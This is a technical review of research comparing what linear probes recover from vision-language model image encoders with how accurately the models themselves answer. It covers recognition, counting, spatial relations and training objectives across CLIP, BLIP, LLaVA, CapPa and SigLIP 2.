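The simplest task was to recognise common objects in Pascal VOC photos and in computer-rendered scenes from PaintSkills, which Cho, Zala and Bansal built to test image generators (*DALL-Eval*, 2022). A harder recognition task used photos of dog breeds (Stanford Dogs) and bird species (CUB). Chandhok and colleagues kept 15 classes from each collection, so guessing is right 6.7% of the time. The 15 bird species, from CUB's 200, include four auklets and four blackbirds.

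The other two tasks used only PaintSkills. One was to count one to four objects, and the other was to identify whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy on both.

The candidate captions for the matching models included "There are two cats" and "Dog is to left of cat". The other models got a question and a list of choices, such as "How many dogs are there in the image?" with the numbers 1 to 4. Chandhok and colleagues asked the LLaVA models to answer in one word, but left this instruction out for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP because it lowered their scores. A program then picked the choice that best matched the output, ignoring differences in punctuation and style.

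Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of the probe on the image encoder, followed by the accuracy of the model's own answer. The two recognition columns are averages over two collections.

| Model | Common objects | Dogs and birds | Counting | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.9 / 96.0 | 94.5 / 77.5 | 93.5 / 49.0 | 47.5 / 31.0 |
| CoCa | 98.8 / 95.3 | 94.0 / 80.8 | 91.7 / 77.0 | 48.0 / 27.3 |
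| ALBEF | 98.5 / 80.7 | 82.8 / 27.9 | 78.1 / 40.0 | 47.0 / 28.0 |
| BLIP-2 | 98.6 / 48.5 | 92.8 / 16.8 | 96.6 / 25.0 | 50.4 / 25.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 99.0 / 84.0 | 92.9 / 12.5 | 96.6 / 82.0 | 50.4 / 26.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 98.0 / 93.6 | 92.1 / 27.3 | 93.0 / 81.0 | 50.2 / 63.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | – | – | 93.1 / 73.8 | 50.5 / 74.0 |
| LLaVA-NEXT 7B | 98.6 / 95.9 | 90.2 / 24.5 | 94.4 / 81.2 | 49.8 / 37.6 |

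On common objects, the gap is under 5 points for CLIP, CoCa and both LLaVA models. BLIP-2's gap is 50 points, which Chandhok and colleagues attribute to the model's lack of instruction tuning. InstructBLIP's much smaller gap supports this, although the two models also have different language decoders (OPT in BLIP-2 and Vicuna in InstructBLIP).

### Dogs and birds

The generative models' largest gaps between probe and response accuracy are mostly on dogs and birds, where the probes scored above 90% but the models answered correctly for 12.5% to 27.3% of the photos. As a check, Chandhok and colleagues gave the questions without the photos to Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5. Vicuna scored 11.6% on dogs and LLaVA-1.5 scored 19.9%, so the photos added only about 8 points.

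The probes had an advantage because they trained on about 100 labelled photos per dog breed and 33 per bird species. CLIP's matching, like LLaVA-1.5, had no labelled photos, but it scored 77.5% with the same kind of image encoder. About 50 points of LLaVA-1.5's 65-point gap therefore remain when it is compared with CLIP's matching instead of the probe. This is probably the strongest evidence in the study that a generative model fails to use information its encoder provides.

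The instruction to answer in one word may have lowered the LLaVA scores. Fourteen of the 15 bird names and 7 of the dog names have more than one word, and the single word "auklet" fits four species. But LLaVA-1.5 did better on birds (34.6%) than on dogs (19.9%), so the instruction is unlikely to be the main problem.

The projection loses little of the information. For dogs and birds, the probe after LLaVA-1.5's projection scored 88.0%, about 4 points lower than the probe before it. BLIP-2's Q-Former doesn't seem to lose much either, as a probe on its 32 vectors scored 92.6% on dogs and birds and 95.3% on counting.

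### Counting

The models differ far more in the accuracy of their counting answers than in their probe scores. CLIP's and CoCa's probe scores differ by at most 2 points, but their answer accuracy differs by 28. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP have the same probe score, but BLIP-2 answered correctly 25% of the time, the score a model would get by always giving the same number.

The gap is 12 to 19 points for the instruction-tuned models. The probe trained on scenes from the same simulator as the test scenes, with the same 13 backgrounds, whereas the models had to count without any examples from that simulator. This advantage could explain a larger share of a gap this size than of the gap for dogs and birds.

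The design of PaintSkills also makes it more likely that the probes relied on how much of the picture the objects cover. In Cho and colleagues' simulator, an object's scale varies only from 13 to 16, so four dogs cover roughly four times as much of the picture as one dog, unless they overlap. A probe could work out the count from the covered area and the kind of object.

### The reversal on spatial relations

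On spatial relations, both LLaVA-1.5 models answered more accurately than the probes on their image encoder. Chandhok and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the low probe scores that the encoder loses spatial information.

LLaVA-1.5 could not have answered so well if its encoder had lost as much information as the probe scores suggest. In the first version of the paper, from 2024, Chandhok and colleagues suggested that language priors helped make up for the missing information. For example, a model might guess that a man is on a chair because that is the usual arrangement. But PaintSkills distributes object positions evenly, and in the 2025 version Vicuna scored only 25.6% without the pictures.

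The probe may have scored 50% because it receives only the image, which does not indicate which object the question is about. LLaVA also receives the question, which names the objects in order. In PaintSkills, a picture of a dog to the left of a car could have the caption "a dog is left of a car", which makes the label "left", or "a car is right of a dog", which makes the label "right". Cho and colleagues distributed objects and relations uniformly, so both labels should be equally common for such pictures.

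The best that any classifier can do from the image alone is to tell whether the objects are side by side or one above the other, and then guess between two labels. Its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\times\text{share of pictures where it gets the axis right}$$

which cannot exceed 50%, apart from luck. The image-encoder probes scored between 47.0% and 50.5%, so they would have got the axis right in 94% to 100% of the pictures. The half point above 50% is within the sampling error for 2,700 test pictures.

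Chandhok and colleagues do not discuss this limit, which is an inference from how Cho and colleagues describe the dataset. The inference holds only if nothing else in a picture reveals which object the caption mentions first. The probes' errors would test it directly, because if the limit is real, almost all of them should confuse left with right or above with below.

The probe scores after the projection fit the same explanation. They stay between 49% and 51% for every model except InstructBLIP, whose score rises to 57.0%. InstructBLIP's Q-Former takes in the question along with the image, so its output can depend on which object the question is about.

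If this is right, the spatial comparison provides little evidence about whether the encoder loses information. The probe was nearly perfect at the part of the task that the image alone determines, and only the models had the information needed for the rest.

### What averaging can hide

Even a probe given the object to locate might fail on averaged patch vectors. If each patch vector were the sum of a vector for the object and a vector for its position, swapping the positions of a dog and a car would leave the average unchanged. This is the same binding problem as with colours, but for positions. Real patch vectors are more complicated, so averaging may preserve some information about which object is where.

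The order of the patch vectors can also convey position, even if no individual vector does, because the language decoder receives them in a fixed order. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, shuffled the patch vectors before they entered LLaVA-1.5's decoder. The 7B model's score for drawing a box around a named object fell from 35.3% to 1.9%, while its score for naming the objects in the picture rose from 58.1% to 62.4%. Shuffling does not change the average of the patch vectors, so a probe on that average cannot use the order information that the model needed to draw the boxes.

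A better spatial probe would keep the patch vectors in order and have access to the names of the two objects. For instance, it could be trained only on pictures of a dog and a car to predict which side the dog is on.

### The response probes and the shuffled labels

To make the comparison fairer, Chandhok and colleagues trained a probe on the decoder's output with the same labelled examples as the other probes. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, this probe scored 81.0% on counting, the same as the model's written answers. Training on labelled examples did not improve accuracy at this stage, which suggests that the counting gap is not due only to a lack of training on PaintSkills.

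This evidence is weaker than it appears because the probe reads the decoder's output vectors, which determine the next word. If the model is about to write "three", those vectors mainly specify that word, and a probe can recover little more than that. An earlier layer could still contain the correct count without affecting this probe's results. Averaging the vectors over a longer answer could also dilute any information the relevant token carries.

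In other cases, the response probe was far more accurate than the text. InstructBLIP named the right bird 13.0% of the time, but the probe on its output scored 60.7%. For BLIP-2 on PaintSkills objects, the text scored 59.0% and the probe 87.0%. In these cases, much of the information passed through the decoder, but the model failed to turn it into one of the listed names.

Chandhok and colleagues retrained the probes with shuffled labels to check that they did not learn the tasks by themselves, but report the results only for LLaVA-NEXT. On spatial relations, scores ranged from 22.5% to 25.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Counting scores were also close to 25% at the encoder and the projection, but the response probe scored 9.0%, which is too far below guessing to be ordinary sampling error with 2,160 test pictures.

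One possible explanation is that pictures with the same answer have nearly the same output vector. A probe trained on shuffled labels would then give each of these four groups whichever label happened to be most common in it. If all four labels were wrong, the probe could be right only on the pictures that LLaVA-NEXT had miscounted, which were 18.8% of the total. Such a low score would not mean the original probe was faulty, but averaging the control over several random shuffles would be more reliable than using one.

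### Decoder size and training data

A larger language decoder narrows the gap for dog breeds without closing it. Chandhok and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaVA-NEXT:

| Decoder size | Dog breeds: encoder probe | Dog breeds: answer | Common objects (Pascal VOC): answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 90.4% | 31.0% | 94.1% |
| 13B | 90.5% | 36.9% | 95.8% |
| 34B | 91.0% | 49.4% | 97.0% |

Going from 7B to 34B raised the accuracy of the model's answers on dog breeds by 18 points, but it was still about 42 points below the probe's accuracy. InstructBLIP also improved on dogs with a 13B decoder, from 12.0% to 26.8%, but its score on Pascal VOC fell from 70.0% to 66.0%.

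LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 11 points higher than the 7B model on spatial relations and 7 points lower on counting. The counting difference may not be real, because the two models scored 79.8% and 80.0% on counting in the 2024 version of the study, and the 13B model's score fell by 6 points in the later version.

Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too few examples of the failed tasks. They found that only about 1,100 of the 665,000 examples used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 (0.17%) were about dog breeds. They also cite earlier evidence that language models learn about such classes from text alone. On this view, the decoder has the breed names and the image vectors have the relevant details, but training has not connected the two. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. An easy test would be to add examples of dog breeds to the training data and repeat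 the measurements.

The same explanation works less well for spatial relations. Chandhok and colleagues point out that about 35% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning examples involve spatial arrangement, compared with 0.2% of LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned images. But LAION-2B still contains more of these examples, about 4 million compared with about 230,000 of the 665,000 in LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning set. LAION-2B was also used to train OpenCLIP, not the original OpenAI CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses.

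The 0.2% figure comes from *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023). Kamath and colleagues found little reliable spatial data in such collections, so the raw number of captions may be misleading. But they also tried giving more weight to captions with prepositions and fine-tuning on their own spatial data, and neither was enough for the models to solve their tests.

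LLaVA-NEXT's low spatial score is also hard to explain by training data alone. It scored 37.6%, while LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 63.0%. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that one reason is the share of spatial examples in LLaVA-NEXT's training data, which was about 26%. But a drop from 35% to 26% seems too small to have such a large effect.

### Damaged and edited pictures

Chandhok and colleagues also measured how the scores changed when they added noise, blur or snow to photos from Pascal VOC. For LLaVA-1.5, the average drop was 6.0 points for the encoder probe, 6.5 for the projection probe and 2.8 for the answers. BLIP-2's answers didn't get worse, but they were right only 38% of the time to begin with. Chandhok and colleagues therefore treat the apparent robustness of the answers as a sign that visual information wasn't reaching the answers.

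Another test used edited photos from MSCOCO. Replacing the background with white raised the score of InstructBLIP's projection probe from 78.5% to 89.2% but lowered the accuracy of the model's answers from 60.0% to 56.1%. Blurring the background raised both measurements. For LLaVA-NEXT, it raised the encoder probe's score by 10.3 points and the accuracy of the answers by 6.7.

They take the smaller gains in the answers as further evidence of lost information. But the probes may have gained more because they use the average of all the patch vectors, which a cluttered background affects. Removing the background lets the object dominate that average. A decoder can already give more weight to the patches that show the object, so it has less to gain from a clean background.

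### The dispute over the image encoder

The title *Response Wide Shut?* is a reply to *Eyes Wide Shut?*, in which Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that the mistakes of generative models stem largely from CLIP's image encoder. They searched for "CLIP-blind" pairs, which are images that CLIP represents as similar despite clear visual differences. A pair qualified if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone.

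They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, for example asking which way a dog is facing. A pair counted as correct only if the model answered both of its questions correctly. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Except for GPT-4V and Gemini, every model, including LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

Tong and colleagues then sorted the questions into nine types, such as orientation, quantity and viewpoint. The types that were hard for CLIP to match also tended to be hard for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, with correlations above 0.7. These correlations are suggestive but imprecise, because with nine data points a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.9, and CLIP's score for each type rests on only 15 pairs. Some types may also be harder for any model, whatever its encoder.

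Chandhok and colleagues accept this account for spatial relations but reject it for recognition and counting, where the encoder probes did well. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Tong and colleagues selected images that CLIP has trouble telling apart. An encoder that counts well in ordinary scenes can still fail on such images.

A high cosine similarity doesn't prove that information is missing, either. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still

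$$\sqrt{2-2\cdot 0.95}\approx 0.32$$

apart, almost a third of their length. A linear probe can pick up a much smaller difference if it is consistent across images. The earlier vectors for one cat and two cats have a similarity of 0.92, and a probe separated them perfectly.

In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) also object that Tong and colleagues compared only CLIP's summary vectors, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors. Li and colleagues tested CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 7B, which share a frozen encoder, on photos that differ only in how two objects are arranged. On the two left-right tests, CLIP scored 49.0% and 54.9%, close to chance, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 96.6% and 98.5%.

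Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA that received only the summary vector. Its left-right scores were 44.2% and 49.0%, while a comparable version with all the patch vectors scored 84.5% and 89.2%. The patch vectors or their order therefore contain information about left and right that LLaVA could not recover from the summary vector.

Li and colleagues also checked whether LLaVA's training data was responsible. Fine-tuning CLIP on the same data, with its image encoder frozen, left its scores at 50.5% and 53.9%. Adding captions with "left" and "right" swapped did not help. They note that they could not train models from scratch or use larger batches, so better data might still matter with more training.

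Access to the question made a large difference. Li and colleagues converted LLaVA-1.5 into a model that answers by cosine similarity, like CLIP. It scored 97.1% and 100% when the prompt used to compute its image vector included the question, and 49.5% and 46.6% when it did not. This is similar to the explanation for the PaintSkills probe results, that the probes had to summarise a picture without access to the question.

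There is strong evidence against blaming the encoder for errors on spatial relations, the one task on which Chandhok and colleagues agree with Tong and colleagues. Similarly, *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) describes language models that identify parts of objects from CLIP's image vectors, although CLIP's own text encoder does so poorly.

Tong and colleagues mixed DINOv2's vectors with CLIP's in LLaVA and retrained the model. Its answers about visual details improved as the share of DINOv2 rose to 75%, though it became worse at following instructions. This suggests that DINOv2 makes some details easier for a language model to use, but CLIP's output may contain those details too.

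### Newer models

The seven models date from 2021 to 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the size of the gap in current models. In tests by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, InternVL3.5 8B, a 2025 model, scored 72.6% for drawing boxes around objects, about twice as high as LLaVA-1.5 7B. It named 83.3% of the objects, compared with 58.1% for LLaVA-1.5 7B. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) studies spatial relations in the recent models Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.

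The problem with averaged vectors seems to affect newer models too. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all of InternVL3.5's image vectors, its box score dropped to 4.7%, while its score for naming objects fell by only 2 points. Using averaged vectors to repeat the spatial comparison on a newer model would therefore risk the same mistake, even if the model's answers were much better.

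## How the type of model changes what the comparison means

Chandhok and colleagues report a probe score and an answer score for every model, but a 15-point probe-response gap can have different causes in CLIP and LLaVA. CLIP answers by comparing vectors, while LLaVA answers by writing text, and errors can arise at more points between the encoder and the answer in LLaVA than in CLIP. Some models can also answer in more than one way, which gives them more than one gap.

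### Contrastive models

In CLIP or SigLIP, the answer depends only on how similar the image vector is to each text vector. If the probe and the matching use the same image vectors, a gap between their results can come from poor agreement between image and text vectors or from the labelled examples that only the probe receives. Better captions, or the single matrix that Koishigarina and colleagues trained, can therefore close much of the gap without changing the image encoder. Misread instructions and oddly phrased answers cannot contribute, because the model receives no question and generates no text.

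### Encoder-decoder models

In an encoder-decoder model, the projection may drop the count, or the decoder may receive it and not use it. The model may also answer with something other than a count, or write a correct answer that the scoring program does not recognise. The gap alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

BLIP-2 was trained to write captions and had no instruction tuning. It is useful to compare with InstructBLIP because the two models have the same probe score on counting. BLIP-2's gap on counting is 72 points and InstructBLIP's is 15, so the difference probably arises after the encoder.

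Instruction tuning on images may not account for the whole 57-point difference. InstructBLIP's decoder had already been instruction-tuned separately, and its Q-Former, unlike BLIP-2's, receives the question. Instruction tuning also did not help on every task. On dog breeds, InstructBLIP scored 12.0%, compared with 23.5% for BLIP-2.

The probes on the decoder's output give some idea of where the answers go wrong. On counting, the probe for BLIP-2 scored 26.0%, about the same as guessing. If BLIP-2 had been writing correct counts in unusual words, its output vectors would probably have differed from count to count, and the probe would have detected this. More lenient scoring of the text would therefore not have helped much. For InstructBLIP on Pascal VOC photos, however, the output probe scored 95.0% and the generated text 70.0%, so most of that gap arises in the last step, between the output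 vectors and a class name that the program accepts.

BLIP-2's scores measure how it responds to questions, but they are poor evidence of what its decoder could do with the image. A caption with a missing number, such as "a photo of ... dogs", would be closer to its training than a question.

### Models with more than one answer

CoCa is the hardest model to classify. Chandhok and colleagues group it with BLIP-2 as an encoder-decoder model in their main text, say in a footnote that it has no language decoder, and call it a hybrid of the two types in their appendix. The appendix is right, and *OpenVision 3* (Zhang and Ren, 2026) likewise describes a multimodal decoder that predicts CoCa's captions token by token.

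CoCa thus has two probe-response gaps, one for its similarity scores and one for its decoder, and only the first is known. The published gap on counting is 91.7 − 77.0 = 14.7 points. The similarity scores depend on a single image vector, while the decoder uses 256 other vectors, and its training rewarded distinguishing "two dogs" from "three dogs". The decoder might count better than the similarity scores do, or worse if it is biased toward common number words.

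CoCa's matching was also 28 points more accurate than CLIP's at counting. The captioning loss could be the reason, since it also trains the image encoder used for matching. But the two models were trained on different data, and the study used the CLIP version that takes larger, 336-pixel images.

The published gaps for ALBEF likewise cover only its similarity scores, not its match classifier. The study also used a smaller, base-sized ALBEF, so the model's low scores are weak evidence about hybrid training in general.

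BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, gives some idea of how much the choice of answer matters. It learned from a contrastive loss, a matching loss and a captioning loss, so it can score a caption by its similarity to the image, with a match classifier, or by how likely its decoder is to generate the caption. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared all three on tests with one right and one wrong caption, where guessing gives 50%. In the last column, the decoder received random noise instead of the picture.

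| Test | Similarity | Match classifier | Caption likelihood | Likelihood with noise image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 81.6% | 90.3% | 95.3% | 80.7% |
| ARO, relations | 63.1% | 58.7% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced words | 85.8% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 75.9% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 73.8% | 81.3% | 91.0% | 77.1% |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 80.3% | 80.7% | 78.7% | 58.7% |

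On SugarCrepe's swapped words, BLIP scored 17 points higher with likelihood than with similarity, so using likelihood would make the gap between its probe and its responses 17 points smaller, whatever the probe scored. The match classifier beat similarity on four of the five tests, by up to 9 points, so ALBEF's classifier might well have done better than ALBEF's published scores. It probably wouldn't have closed ALBEF's 38-point gap in counting, although no one seems to have checked.

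A model that scores captions by likelihood can do well without using the image. On ARO's relations, BLIP scored 87.6% with noise in place of the image (the noise column) and only 1.5 points more with the real image. The wrong captions are often implausible sentences, so a decoder can reject them based on language alone.

### Scoring candidates by likelihood

For a caption $t_c$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_m$ and an image $x$, the decoder's log-likelihood is

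$$\log P(t_c\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log P(y_k\mid y_1,\dots,y_{k-1},x)$$

The whole caption is already available, so the decoder can compute all the terms in one pass without generating anything. Lin and colleagues divide the sum by $m$ to avoid penalizing long captions, then choose the caption with the highest result.

The score favours captions that are common in the training data. By Bayes' rule, $P(t_c\mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x\mid t_c)\,P(t_c)$. If every answer is equally common in the test, the best choice is the one with the highest $P(x\mid t_c)$, which means dividing by $P(t_c)$. Lin and colleagues use a version of adjustable strength:

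$$S(c)=\log P(t_c\mid x)-\alpha\log P(t_c)$$

The correction ranges from none at $\alpha=0$ to complete at $\alpha=1$. They estimated $P(t_c)$ by averaging the caption's likelihood over images of random noise, and found that one to three images were enough.

Suppose a picture shows three dogs, and the decoder gives "two" a probability of 0.50 and "three" 0.35. For noise images, it gives "two" 0.60 and "three" 0.20. Without correction, the answer is "two". With full correction, the scores correspond to 0.50/0.60 = 0.83 for "two" and 0.35/0.20 = 1.75 for "three", so the answer is "three". Any $\alpha$ above about 0.32 gives the right answer.

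The correction adds a fixed amount to each candidate's score, regardless of the picture. A linear probe's offsets $b$, which it learns from labelled examples, do the same. Using an uncorrected likelihood therefore puts the decoder at a disadvantage unrelated to vision.

This disadvantage can be large. On ImageNet, BLIP's accuracy was 18.6% with uncorrected likelihood and 36.2% with full correction. It reached 40.0% with an $\alpha$ of 0.67, which Lin and colleagues chose using one labelled image per class. The match classifier scored 37.4%. Using only the uncorrected likelihood would make the probe-response gap about 18 points larger than using the full correction.

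On other tests, full correction lowers BLIP's score, from 91.0% to 85.5% on SugarCrepe's swapped words and from 89.1% to 68.1% on ARO's relations. The ARO drop is not necessarily a failure, because the correction removes the gains that came from the decoder giving odd sentences a low probability. But noise images give only a rough estimate of $P(t_c)$, and full correction can favour rare captions too much. Choosing the $\alpha$ that works best on labelled examples also means the result is no longer strictly zero-shot.

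### Ways of reading an answer that suit every type

Models trained to answer questions can score image-text matches in another way. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) turns each caption into a yes-or-no question about the picture and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. The question-answering model then works much like ALBEF's match classifier.

| Way of reading the answer | Models that allow it | What can change the score besides the image |
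|---|---|---|
| Similarity | CLIP, SigLIP, CoCa, ALBEF, BLIP | Wording of the captions |
| Match classifier, or probability of "Yes" | ALBEF and BLIP, or question-answering models | Wording, and a tendency to accept some captions for any picture |
| Likelihood of each candidate | CoCa, BLIP, BLIP-2, LLaVA | Wording, length, and how common each candidate is |
| Multiple choice | Instruction-tuned models | Order of the choices, and how well the model follows instructions |
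| Free text, matched to a list | Instruction-tuned models; BLIP-2 with difficulty | Synonyms, answer length and the matching rules |

The first three allow comparison across types, because the researcher can give every model the same candidate sentences, score each sentence separately and take the one with the highest score. In multiple choice, the model sees the alternatives before it answers, which CLIP never does. Chandhok and colleagues combined the last two for the generative models. This is a reasonable test of how people use such models, but it does not measure the same thing as CLIP's similarity scores.

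Researchers can use both kinds of score to break down a generative model's gap. With $A$ for accuracy,

$$A_{\text{probe}}-A_{\text{text}}=(A_{\text{probe}}-A_{\text{corrected}})+(A_{\text{corrected}}-A_{\text{raw}})+(A_{\text{raw}}-A_{\text{text}})$$

where "raw" and "corrected" refer to likelihood scoring. The first difference suggests how much information fails to affect the decoder's probabilities, apart from any advantage the probe gets from its labels. The second shows the effect of preferring common answers, and the third shows the effect of writing and matching free text. Any of them can be negative.

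### Changing only the training objective

Models of different types usually also differ in training data, size and image resolution. For *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023), Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues trained contrastive models and captioning models on the same billion images with web captions to isolate the effect of the training objective. All the models had the same kind of image encoder, were trained for nine passes through the data and needed almost the same computing time.

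The better captioning model, CapPa, predicts the whole caption at once in three quarters of the training examples. In those examples, the decoder predicts each word from the image without using the earlier words, so the encoder has to supply the information for every word. The table gives results for the larger encoder, ViT-L/14.

| Measurement | Contrastive | CapPa |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe, full training set | 84.2% | 83.0% |
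| ImageNet, probe that learns how to pool the patches | 85.9% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet, linear probe, 10 images per class | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet, the model's own answer, zero-shot | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| General questions about photos (VQAv2), new decoder | 68.5% | 70.9% |
| Questions about objects and relations (GQA), new decoder | 55.3% | 58.3% |
| Questions about text in images (OCR-VQA), new decoder | 61.3% | 65.6% |

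The two encoders score about equally well on linear probes, but CapPa's zero-shot score is 7 points lower. With the full training set, the gap between probe and zero-shot scores is 13 points for the contrastive model and 19 for CapPa. Judging the encoders by zero-shot scores alone would lead to the wrong conclusion that captioning produces a worse image encoder.

CapPa scores each class by the likelihood of its bare name, with no correction for common names. BLIP gained 18 points on ImageNet from that correction, so CapPa might also have gained. Tschannen and colleagues didn't try to optimise this score, but they did train a new text encoder to match CapPa's frozen image encoder. Zero-shot accuracy then reached 77.5%, compared with 76.6% for the contrastive model after the same treatment. Part of CapPa's rise comes from differences in how they ran the two tests, since the contrastive model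 scored almost 4 points higher in the second test even with its original text encoder. Still, most of CapPa's shortfall seems to come from how its decoder scores class names.

The linear probe isn't neutral between the two types either. With the smaller encoder, ViT-B/16, the contrastive model led CapPa by 1.9 points under a linear probe and by 0.6 under a probe that learned how to pool the patch vectors. Tschannen and colleagues suggest that contrastive training makes the average of the patch vectors easier to separate linearly because it applies a linear layer to that average. A captioning decoder can select among the patch vectors, so its training does less to shape the average. With the larger encoder, the contrastive model's lead on difficult photos (ImageNet-A) shrank from 17.5 points to 2.9 when the probe learned to pool.

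CapPa's advantage on language tasks depends on the decoder. The results in the table come from a decoder trained from scratch on each frozen encoder. When the decoder was instead T5, a frozen language model, CapPa's lead on VQAv2 with the smaller encoders grew from 1.6 points to 6.5. Captioning therefore seems to produce vectors that an existing language model can use more easily, a difference that the ImageNet probes don't show.

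The data, the training setup and the type of encoder matter as well as the objective. In the same test, OpenAI's CLIP, at the larger size, scored 70.4% on VQAv2 and 58.7% on GQA, about 2 and 3 points above the contrastive model that Tschannen and colleagues trained. Two contrastive models with different data and training can thus differ about as much as a contrastive model and a captioning model trained on the same data. Captioning's disadvantage in zero-shot accuracy was largest with a ResNet-50 image encoder, the kind Radford and colleagues used when they found caption prediction inefficient.

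Captioning models did far better than contrastive models at choosing between similar captions. On SugarCrepe's swapped words, the simpler captioning model, Cap, scored 84.0% and the contrastive model 63.2%. Tschannen and colleagues take the SugarCrepe results as strong evidence that captioning teaches abilities that contrastive training does not, because a decoder given no image is supposed to do no better than chance. But BLIP scored 77.1% on this test when given noise instead of an image. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, also found that the wording alone had a strong effect. Their models chose the right caption about 79% of the time on the replaced and swapped words, and about 65% of the time when both captions came with an unrelated picture. The captioning model's lead is probably partly real, but some of it comes from knowing which sentences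 are plausible.

### Encoders that combine losses

SigLIP 2 was trained both to match images with text and to generate text, but the released model can answer only by matching. Tschannen and colleagues gave the sigmoid loss and a decoder loss equal weight, then released the model without the decoder. The decoder had learned to write captions, to predict a box around the object that a phrase describes, and to describe the contents of a given box. In the last fifth of training, they added two losses that use only images.

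On ImageNet, these changes barely affected the gap. For one encoder size (So400m, at 224 pixels), zero-shot accuracy rose from 82.2% for SigLIP to 83.2% for SigLIP 2, and the accuracy of a 10-image classifier from 78.2% to 79.5%. The gap went from −4.0 to −3.7 points. The larger gains were in tasks that depend on individual patches. In one test, Tschannen and colleagues trained a small decoder on each frozen encoder to find the object that a phrase describes:

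| Encoder, size L | Pre-training | Correct boxes (RefCOCO) |
|---|---|---|
| CapPa | Captions | 64.2% |
| SigLIP | Matching | 67.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | Matching, captions, boxes and image-only losses | 86.0% |
| LocCa | Captions and boxes | 88.3% |

The SigLIP 2 paper attributes the model's gain to the decoder loss. Since CapPa did no better than SigLIP, the training on boxes must have mattered much more than the captions. SigLIP 2's similarity score would hardly reveal this improvement, because it compares a caption with one vector for the whole image.

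It is less clear how much SigLIP 2 improves the answers of a larger model. When Tschannen and colleagues connected frozen encoders to the language model Gemma 2 and fine-tuned the combined model on each task, SigLIP 2 clearly beat SigLIP. *UltraViT* (2026) cites evidence that the two perform almost the same after LLaVA's fine-tuning. Both findings could be true, since the models were trained differently.

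Other work tests the losses separately. In *FLAT* (2026), a model trained without the contrastive loss scored 13.6 at finding the right text for an image, compared with 51.5 for one trained without the captioning loss. The first model did better on caption quality, with a CIDEr score of 139.2 compared with 117.1. The two kinds of answer in a hybrid model can therefore differ widely, which is another reason not to judge CoCa's decoder by its similarity scores. *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) combines the contrastive loss with image reconstruction instead of captioning. Its linear probe scored 72.5% with both losses, 70.8% without reconstruction and 71.6% for an ordinary CLIP model, so the benefit was small.

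Which training objective works better can also depend on how much of the image the text describes. *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (2026) compares encoders trained on chest X-rays and finds that captioning works better than contrastive training for whole images, but cautions that this result depends on the spatial scale.

Brown and colleagues ran the most closely matched comparison to date. They trained the same encoder with each of four objectives, using the same images and amount of computing, and then trained each resulting encoder jointly with a new 1.7-billion-parameter language model. The probe scores were measured before this joint training, and the answer scores are averages over 16 sets of questions about images.

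| Encoder's training | ImageNet linear probe | Average answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (MetaCLIP) | 73.0% | 47.5% |
| Captioning (Cap) | 72.0% | 48.3% |
| Captioning (CapPa) | 69.6% | 47.2% |
| Images only (WebSSL) | 61.5% | 49.3% |
| None | – | 49.0% |

The encoder with the worst probe score led to the best answers, though by a small margin. Longer contrastive pre-training raised the probe's accuracy from 80.4% to 84.4% in a separate test with more probe data, but the answers got slightly worse. The probes tested only recognition of ImageNet's classes, while the questions also covered charts, diagrams and spatial relations. Joint training also changed the encoders after they were probed, so the probe scores don't describe the encoders the models used to answer. An encoder that started with random weights did as well as most of the others.

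Many of the correct answers didn't need an image. Brown and colleagues trained and tested a text-only model with blank images, and it averaged 28%, so vision accounts for only about 20 points of a 48% score.

### A fair comparison of three models

To test whether contrastive, hybrid and encoder-decoder models differ in how well they use the counts in their image vectors, a researcher would ideally train a CLIP-style model, a CoCa-style model and a plain captioning model on the same image-text pairs, with the same image encoder, resolution and number of examples. Based on figures from Tschannen and colleagues, training on 9 billion examples takes about 4,000 TPU-hours with the smaller encoder. Testing released models takes much less compute, but any difference between them could come from their training data.

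The test pictures would show one to four objects, with each count equally common. The total area of the objects would vary independently of their number, and some backgrounds would appear only in the test set. Counting suits this comparison better than judging left and right because the picture alone determines the answer, so a probe doesn't need to be given a question.

For each model, the researcher would train a linear probe on the average of the encoder's patch vectors and a second probe that learns to pool them. Both probes would use the same 10, 100 and 1,000 pictures per count for all three models. If only the linear probe favours the contrastive model, that advantage probably comes from how the model's patch vectors average rather than how much information they contain.

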